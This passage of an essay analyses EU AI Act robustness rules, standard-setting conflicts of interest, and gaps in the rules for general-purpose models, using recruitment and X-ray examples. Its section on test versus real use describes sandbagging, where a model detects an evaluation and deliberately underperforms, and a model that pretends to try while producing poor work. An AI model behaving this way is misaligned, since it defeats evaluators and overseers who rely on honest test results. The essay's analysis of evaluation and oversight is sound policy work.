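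IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* describes the European Trustworthy AI Association, which the partners created to preserve and spread the programme's results. An association can keep documents and software available, but it also needs people to correct errors and test the tools on new kinds of model.

TEF-Health has a similar timing problem because its funding period ends on 31 December 2027, seven months before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices. The X-ray company could therefore lose its subsidised test site just as demand rises. TEF-Health's roadmap includes operations beyond the project from 2028, along with published standards for AI in medical devices, but the company should still finish any tests it needs by the end of 2027.

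EU research grants fund more short projects. GuardAI, which works on the robustness of AI that runs on local devices, produced a *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) in a work package that also covers dissemination and a certification roadmap. Such reviews can help a project fit its results to existing standards, but they do not provide a permanent team to defend a method in committee. *The Sandbox Configurator*, a 2025 framework for technical assessment in regulatory sandboxes, suggests another way to provide lasting support. If national sandboxes shared the same testing tools, the authorities running them would have a reason to maintain those tools.

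The published examples also cover a narrow range of systems. Classifying welds and sorting pictures into ten categories both involve images and a fixed list of answers. A tester can brighten or blur a photograph and still know the correct answer. But rewording a CV may change the information it contains about the applicant, and a language model that writes an assessment can give many acceptable answers.

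The institutes know about this gap. IRT SystemX plans new projects on large language models, generative AI and systems that combine AI with physical or human knowledge. But a provider of recruitment software needs evidence by December 2027, and a method that worked on welds should not count as proven for CVs until someone has tested it on CVs.

### Writing, selling and applying the same test

An organisation that helps write a test can also earn money from it. IABG, for example, is a German technology company, not a public research institute. In *Safeguarding AI*, it offers AI safety assessments and says it initiated DIN SPEC 92005, a document on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, to support its own developments. A DIN SPEC is easier to produce than a full standard because a small group can write it without the same broad consensus, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the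 AI Act.

Research institutes can face the same conflict. Suppose an institute sells a tool that tests X-ray software on blurred images and also has an expert in the working group on robustness. After studying blur for years, the expert may sincerely believe it is the best test. But a clause requiring blur tests would bring the institute customers, while one requiring tests on images from new hospitals might not. A second conflict arises if the institute helps the company improve its classifier and later tests the result.

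These bodies' practical experience is also the best argument for letting them take part. In Austria, the certifier TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz created an audit catalogue, which auditors used on working AI systems. The partners then extended the criteria based on those audits. A committee that excluded everyone who sells or applies tests would lose this kind of knowledge. Under the AI Act, notified bodies are expected to take part in standardisation or at least keep up with it.

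Article 31 of the Act limits the danger at the testing stage by requiring notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and barring them from activities, particularly consultancy, that might compromise their judgement. This matters for TEF-Health, which brings notified bodies, hospitals and research organisations together in what it calls a "one-stop" service. A notified body that advised the X-ray company there on its classifier's design should not assess that classifier afterwards.

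Laboratories can also seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. It requires them to identify and reduce risks to their impartiality and to validate any methods they develop themselves. An accreditation body checks whether they comply. This offers some protection when an institute applies its own robustness test, but accreditation does not cover how the institute's expert argued in JTC 21.

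Protection against conflicts of interest is weaker at the drafting stage. Members of the European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy, must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission rejected the same rule for standards committees because it would exclude companies that provide AI systems and much of the technical expertise. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but not to a disclosure rule, which would let experts stay on the committee if they publicly declared which tests their employers sell. Such a rule would fit the Ombudsman's call in November 2026 for more transparency.

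Before adopting a proposed test, JTC 21 could also ask a second institute that earns no income from the method to repeat the test. For the X-ray classifier, the institute would first run the test on the same images to see whether it got the same result. It would then use images from another hospital to see whether passing the test predicted how well the classifier worked there.

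## What the requirements leave uncovered for frontier models

Article 15 and its supporting standards apply to high-risk AI systems. The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have separate rules, in which robustness mainly means resistance to attack. If a company builds recruitment software on another company's language model, it must show that the software works on unfamiliar CVs, but the model's supplier has no matching duty.

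### Two sets of rules on robustness

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, including some that its developer did not train it for. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

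In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found no counterpart to Article 15's robustness requirement among the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models do not have to make them resilient to distribution shift or noisy data. The Act gives no reason for the omission, but Nolte and colleagues suggest that it may stem from the political negotiations, since the first draft did not cover general-purpose models.

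The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with Article 55. It requires safeguards, such as filters that block instructions for making weapons, to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). It does not require a model to perform ordinary tasks equally well in different languages, such as summarising a nurse's CV as well in Latvian as in English.

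Two other passages in the Code come closer to distribution shift. One lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. One recruitment tool's mistakes would not qualify, but the failure of hundreds of tools after the same model update might, because the Code also lists the number of business users as a source of risk. The provider decides whether a risk meets these conditions. The only risks it must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

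The other passage requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning their results are a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Providers can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. The requirement applies to the test rather than the model, so a provider that correctly predicted poor performance in Latvian would have met it.

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
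|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes in the data | Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle (Article 15) | No express requirement |
| Deliberate attacks | Resilience to attempts to alter use, outputs or performance (Article 15) | Adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) and safeguards that withstand attack (Code) |
| Pass mark | Metrics and thresholds set before testing (Article 9) | Measurable risk tiers defined by the provider (Code) |
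| Outside check | A notified body for some systems (Article 43) | Independent evaluators, with exceptions (Code) |
| Effect of following the guidance | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited a standard | No presumption |

Evaluations under the Code also have a different aim, which is to find the most that a model can do, because underestimating its ability to help build a weapon would be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reported practice with the Code, mentions "pass@5" results in weapons-related tests. Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If single attempts succeed 16% of the time and are independent, the pass@5 score is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

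An employer needs a tool that is right every time, but a high capability score is weak evidence of that consistency. A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass@5 score, the chance of getting at least one of five attempts right, of almost 100%, but it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

### Why no harmonised standard covers the models

Article 40 of the EU AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, so the EU could write harmonised standards for them. But the European Commission tied its June 2025 request for standards to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, which set requirements for high-risk systems and their providers. The Commission confirms in its FAQ that the standards in development focus on high-risk systems and that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

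Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the Code before starting on standards. Companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting has some merit, because tests chosen too early could no longer suit the models by the time the standard is finished.

Until then, the Code fills the gap. The think tank interface describes it as more or less a manual for compliance, which also indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

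### Building on another company's model

The recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of who made the model inside it. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model embedded in such a system has to meet the rules for high-risk systems as well as those for general-purpose models. They also interpret Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, before the provider combines the results.

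The company cannot easily do this alone. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that safety standards typically assume developers fully control the data, design and evaluation. The recruitment company controls only its instructions to the model, any extra training and the surrounding software.

Article 25 is meant to solve this by requiring the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. This applies even if the supplier releases its model under an open-source licence. Under the Code, a company can also ask for information about a model's capabilities and limitations, and the supplier normally has 14 days to provide it, according to the law firm Kennedys. But Article 55 does not require suppliers to measure how much performance falls on Latvian CVs, so the supplier may have no figure to give.

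An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If its personnel department starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer arguably changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, which would make the employer the provider under Article 25. It would then need its own evidence of robustness, but few personnel departments have test data or engineers.

### No bounded operating domain

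The X-ray company could describe its operating domain with a short list of scanners, views and patients. Pouget and Zuhdi note that general-purpose models have no intended purpose or a very general one, while conventional risk management assumes a specific use. The same model would have to meet different requirements when giving medical advice than when running a job interview.

Even a crude list of conditions soon becomes too long to test. Suppose a tester chose 100 professional tasks, the EU's 24 official languages and 20 types of document, which makes 48,000 combinations. Showing 80% success with 95% confidence takes at least 14 cases per combination, all answered correctly, so the tester would have to grade at least 672,000 answers. The list would still leave out the wording of users' instructions, which can vary without limit.

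A pass mark for the model alone would therefore apply only to the tasks in the test. The recruitment company, by contrast, can limit its product to, say, nursing vacancies in three languages and test it for that use. The Code does require evaluations to match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. But these evaluations are meant to assess systemic risks, so the supplier does not have to test the model on nursing vacancies.

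### Undisclosed training data

Measuring how the data in use differ from the training data requires knowing what the training data were. Pouget and Zuhdi report that 240 AI-based medical devices received a CE mark in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology. Regulators could judge these devices without AI standards partly because most had a narrow use and developers had trained them on well-defined, closed datasets. General-purpose models learn from huge collections of text, code, images and sound that even their developers find hard to examine.

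The AI Act requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary does not show whether the training data included a particular CV. This matters for any pass/fail test, because overlap between the test and training data can change the result. In the X-ray example, an assessor found 30 test patients who were also in the training data, and removing them turned a pass into a fail. The recruitment company and its assessor could not make that correction, because neither has a list of what the model was trained on.

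Under the Code, model providers are to keep test data out of training, for instance by removing files that contain "canary strings", unique markers that identify test files. This helps with public benchmarks that include these markers. For its own tests, the recruitment company could use CVs written after the model's training ended. A standard could require this without forcing the supplier to reveal its training data, but the supplier would have to state when training ended, and the company would need new CVs whenever the model changed.

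### Answers without a single correct version

An X-ray either shows pneumonia or does not, even if experts sometimes disagree. But a language model can write many acceptable assessments of the same applicant, so its output needs a grader. In large tests, the grader is often another language model, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose 90% of a tool's assessments are acceptable in English and 80% in Latvian. The table shows what a tester would measure with three combinations of language and grader.

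| Assessments | Truly acceptable | Good ones the grader rejects | Bad ones the grader accepts | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Latvian, equally good grader | 80% | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| Latvian, lenient grader | 80% | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The true drop is ten percentage points. The measured drop is eight points with a grader that is equally good in both languages, and two with one that is lenient in Latvian. If the tolerance were five points, the tool would fail with the first grader and pass with the second. The distribution shift affects the lenient grader as well as the tool, and the grader's leniency hides most of the tool's drop in performance.

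A standard could require providers to measure the grader's error rates separately in each condition, using a sample graded by people. The Code already lists blind grading and reports of agreement between graders as ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Providers can also test properties that do have a correct answer. For example, an assessment must not mention a qualification missing from the CV, and replacing the applicant's name should not change the ranking. These checks are easier to verify, but an assessment can pass them all and still predict poorly who would do the job well.

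### Agents that change their own inputs

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, write to them, read their replies and arrange interviews. Its first message influences who replies, so the agent partly determines the data it receives later.

Small errors can therefore grow. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If mistakes do not affect later steps, it makes 0.5 mistakes per task on average. Now suppose that the first mistake puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, such as a conversation with the wrong candidate, and that every later step is also wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then

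50 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 ≈ 11.

Real agents fall between these extremes because they sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. A test with 50 separate, prepared situations would measure a 1% error rate in both cases. A pass/fail standard for agents would have to require tests of whole tasks in a realistic environment, scored by how many the agent completes correctly. It would also have to specify how the simulated candidates behave, because they supply most of the inputs.

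Article 15's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, which excludes many agents. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to address feedback loops in other systems under paragraph 1, because the loops can reduce accuracy. That reading would cover the recruitment agent, but it rests on the general requirement of consistent performance and gives the provider no method for addressing the loops.

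### Behaviour in tests and in use

A confidence bound is useful only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of "sandbagging", where a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Its definition of deception includes this behaviour.

A model could also perform differently in tests and in real use without any deception, if it responds to how a task is described. Suppose the recruitment software writes acceptable assessments of 88% of applicants when its instructions describe the task as a benchmark, but of only 82% when they describe it as a real vacancy. If a standard required at least 84%, the software would pass with the benchmark instructions but fail with the real-vacancy ones.

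A limit on the drop could also miss the problem. The six-point drop is within the eight-point tolerance from the X-ray example, even though the share of unacceptable assessments rises by half, from 12% to 18%. A tester would need about 440 independent assessments under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large with 95% confidence.

A standard that measured only success rates would also fail to distinguish a model that openly refuses a task, which is sometimes the right response, from one that pretends to try and produces poor work. Testers would have to record open refusals separately and read enough of the work to find concealed failures.

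To test whether the description affects the rankings, the recruitment company could submit the same CVs twice, once as a benchmark and once as applications for a real vacancy, and require the rankings to agree. This test resembles the matched pairs in the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, and an assessor could repeat it. It would miss the effects of any description that nobody had thought to compare.

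Training could make test results misleading in another way. If a provider trained its model on cases like those in a published test, the score might rise without any improvement in the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

Keeping the exact questions secret would not prevent this if the provider knew their general form. A pass would be stronger evidence if the standard also required an audit in a format the provider had not seen.

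### Updates to the underlying model

A good result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The causes of material change listed in the Code include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power during use.

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a provider releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier safety justification. For its most capable models, the provider must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, unless an exception applies. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a provider changed its model every month, an evaluation of that length would take almost as long as each version was in use.

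A provider can avoid parts of this process if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This works for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model is usually less able to help an attacker. But it is the wrong test for recruitment software, because a model that had become worse at reading CVs could pass it. The provider might then skip an evaluation when the recruitment company needed one.

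The recruitment company can protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to keep the tested version available, announce changes in advance and provide early access to the new version. The company could then rerun its own tests before switching. Without such a contract, the product's performance could change suddenly even though the company had not changed its own code.

### Requirements for processes

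One response to these gaps is to regulate how companies manage risk instead of setting a pass mark for each model. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a detailed checklist for one such requirement. Under the Code, companies must decide who oversees, manages and monitors risks, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. An inspector could check, for instance, that the executive who monitors risk is not also responsible for developing the product.

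Such requirements work for any model and remain usable when the technology changes, but they are too easy to satisfy. For example, a provider could comply with a rule that only required it to monitor its model, even if its monitoring missed most failures.

Process rules are more informative when they produce evidence that outsiders can examine. The Code requires providers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one output in five had a particular defect, there would be about a 33% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need to do so to detect rare failures.

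### External evaluation

Independent evaluators can choose tests that the provider did not expect. Under the Code, they must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. The provider should give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. After release, a provider normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

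Providers also must not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. This protects the actual test questions, but a provider could still write similar cases and train on those.

The Code also lets a provider proceed without an external evaluator if it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. The provider must then take the extra uncertainty into account, but it decides how much that uncertainty matters. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the check without stopping a release.

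The EU is building its own evaluation capacity. A July action plan from the European Commission includes a call to establish it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November, Woollacott reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (2026) that the AI Office had set up a consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and the French metrology laboratory LNE. Capgemini will develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models on demand.

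The consortium works on cyber risk, such as models that find software vulnerabilities or organise large attacks. It aims to standardise these evaluations, which could make results from different models easier to compare. It will not tell the recruitment company how a model performs on unfamiliar CVs. LNE's measurement experience would be useful for that too, but the AI Office would have to commission the work. The Office would also have to check whether the consultancies advise any of the companies whose models they assess.

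The AI Office may be limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster recruitment. With too few specialists, the office would depend on the providers' own reports, no matter how much access it could demand.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Code requires something similar of providers, who must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, state their safety margins and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

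The recruitment company could use the same structure for robustness. Its main claim might be that the software ranks nurses' CVs equally well in German and Polish. The evidence would include test results in both languages, the grader's error rates and a comparison of different task descriptions. The company would also list its assumptions, such as that the supplier has not changed the model. If one of these became false, the company would have to stop relying on the claim until it had new evidence.

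An assurance case suits frontier models better than a single score does, because the company can combine several imperfect tests and must explain how they fit together. But two assessors may disagree about whether the argument is convincing. A standard could narrow the disagreement by listing the assumptions every case must address, including those about changes of model version, contamination of the test data and differences between testing and use. An assessor could then fail a case that left one out, although judging how well a case addressed them would still require expertise.

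### Limits on deployment

When the evidence is too weak, a provider can limit what the system does. The Code requires providers to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. It also suggests gradual access, beginning with vetted users. These measures work poorly once a provider has published a model's parameters, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

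The recruitment company can set more precise limits by restricting the agent to certain vacancies and languages, giving it access to fewer tools, and requiring a person to approve messages to candidates. These limits partly restore the bounded operating domain that the general model lacks.

Regular checks can also stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a recruiter in the 50-step example reviews the agent's work after every ten steps and corrects any mistakes. The expected number of wrong steps falls from about 11 to 2.7, even though the agent itself is no more accurate. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a recruiter who sees mostly correct work will overlook some mistakes. The checks also take time, which reduces the benefit of using an agent.

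### Should Article 15 apply to models?

The EU could close the legal gap by extending Article 15 to general-purpose models, but there is a good argument against doing so. Robustness depends on a stated use and a tolerance for error, which a model on its own doesn't have. An error rate that is harmless when the model suggests birthday messages may be unacceptable when it ranks job applicants.

The number of models is another reason for caution. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years. Requiring robustness tests for all of them would occupy scarce evaluators with models that might never become part of a high-risk system.

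Leaving everything to the companies that build on the models also has a drawback. If 40 recruitment companies use the same model, each may have to discover separately that it performs poorly in Latvian, and none can correct the training that caused the weakness. The supplier could test once and share the result. Nolte and colleagues call for more research on how robust general-purpose models with systemic risk are to ordinary changes in data, because the law does not address the problem.

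Article 15 should therefore keep applying to systems and their uses, but model suppliers should have to provide more of the evidence. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend a standard set of information about each model, covering its training data, potential biases and performance, along with guidance on how other developers should evaluate it. They cite as a precedent IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, which requires a manufacturer that uses another company's software to assess its safety and to add controls and tests when the supplier's documentation is inadequate.

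The recruitment company would benefit most from results for each version of the model, broken down by language and type of task, with the test method and known failures. The company would still have to show that its own product works on the CVs it will receive. If the supplier refused to provide the results, the company could choose a different model or run more tests itself, and its assessor would know which evidence was missing.
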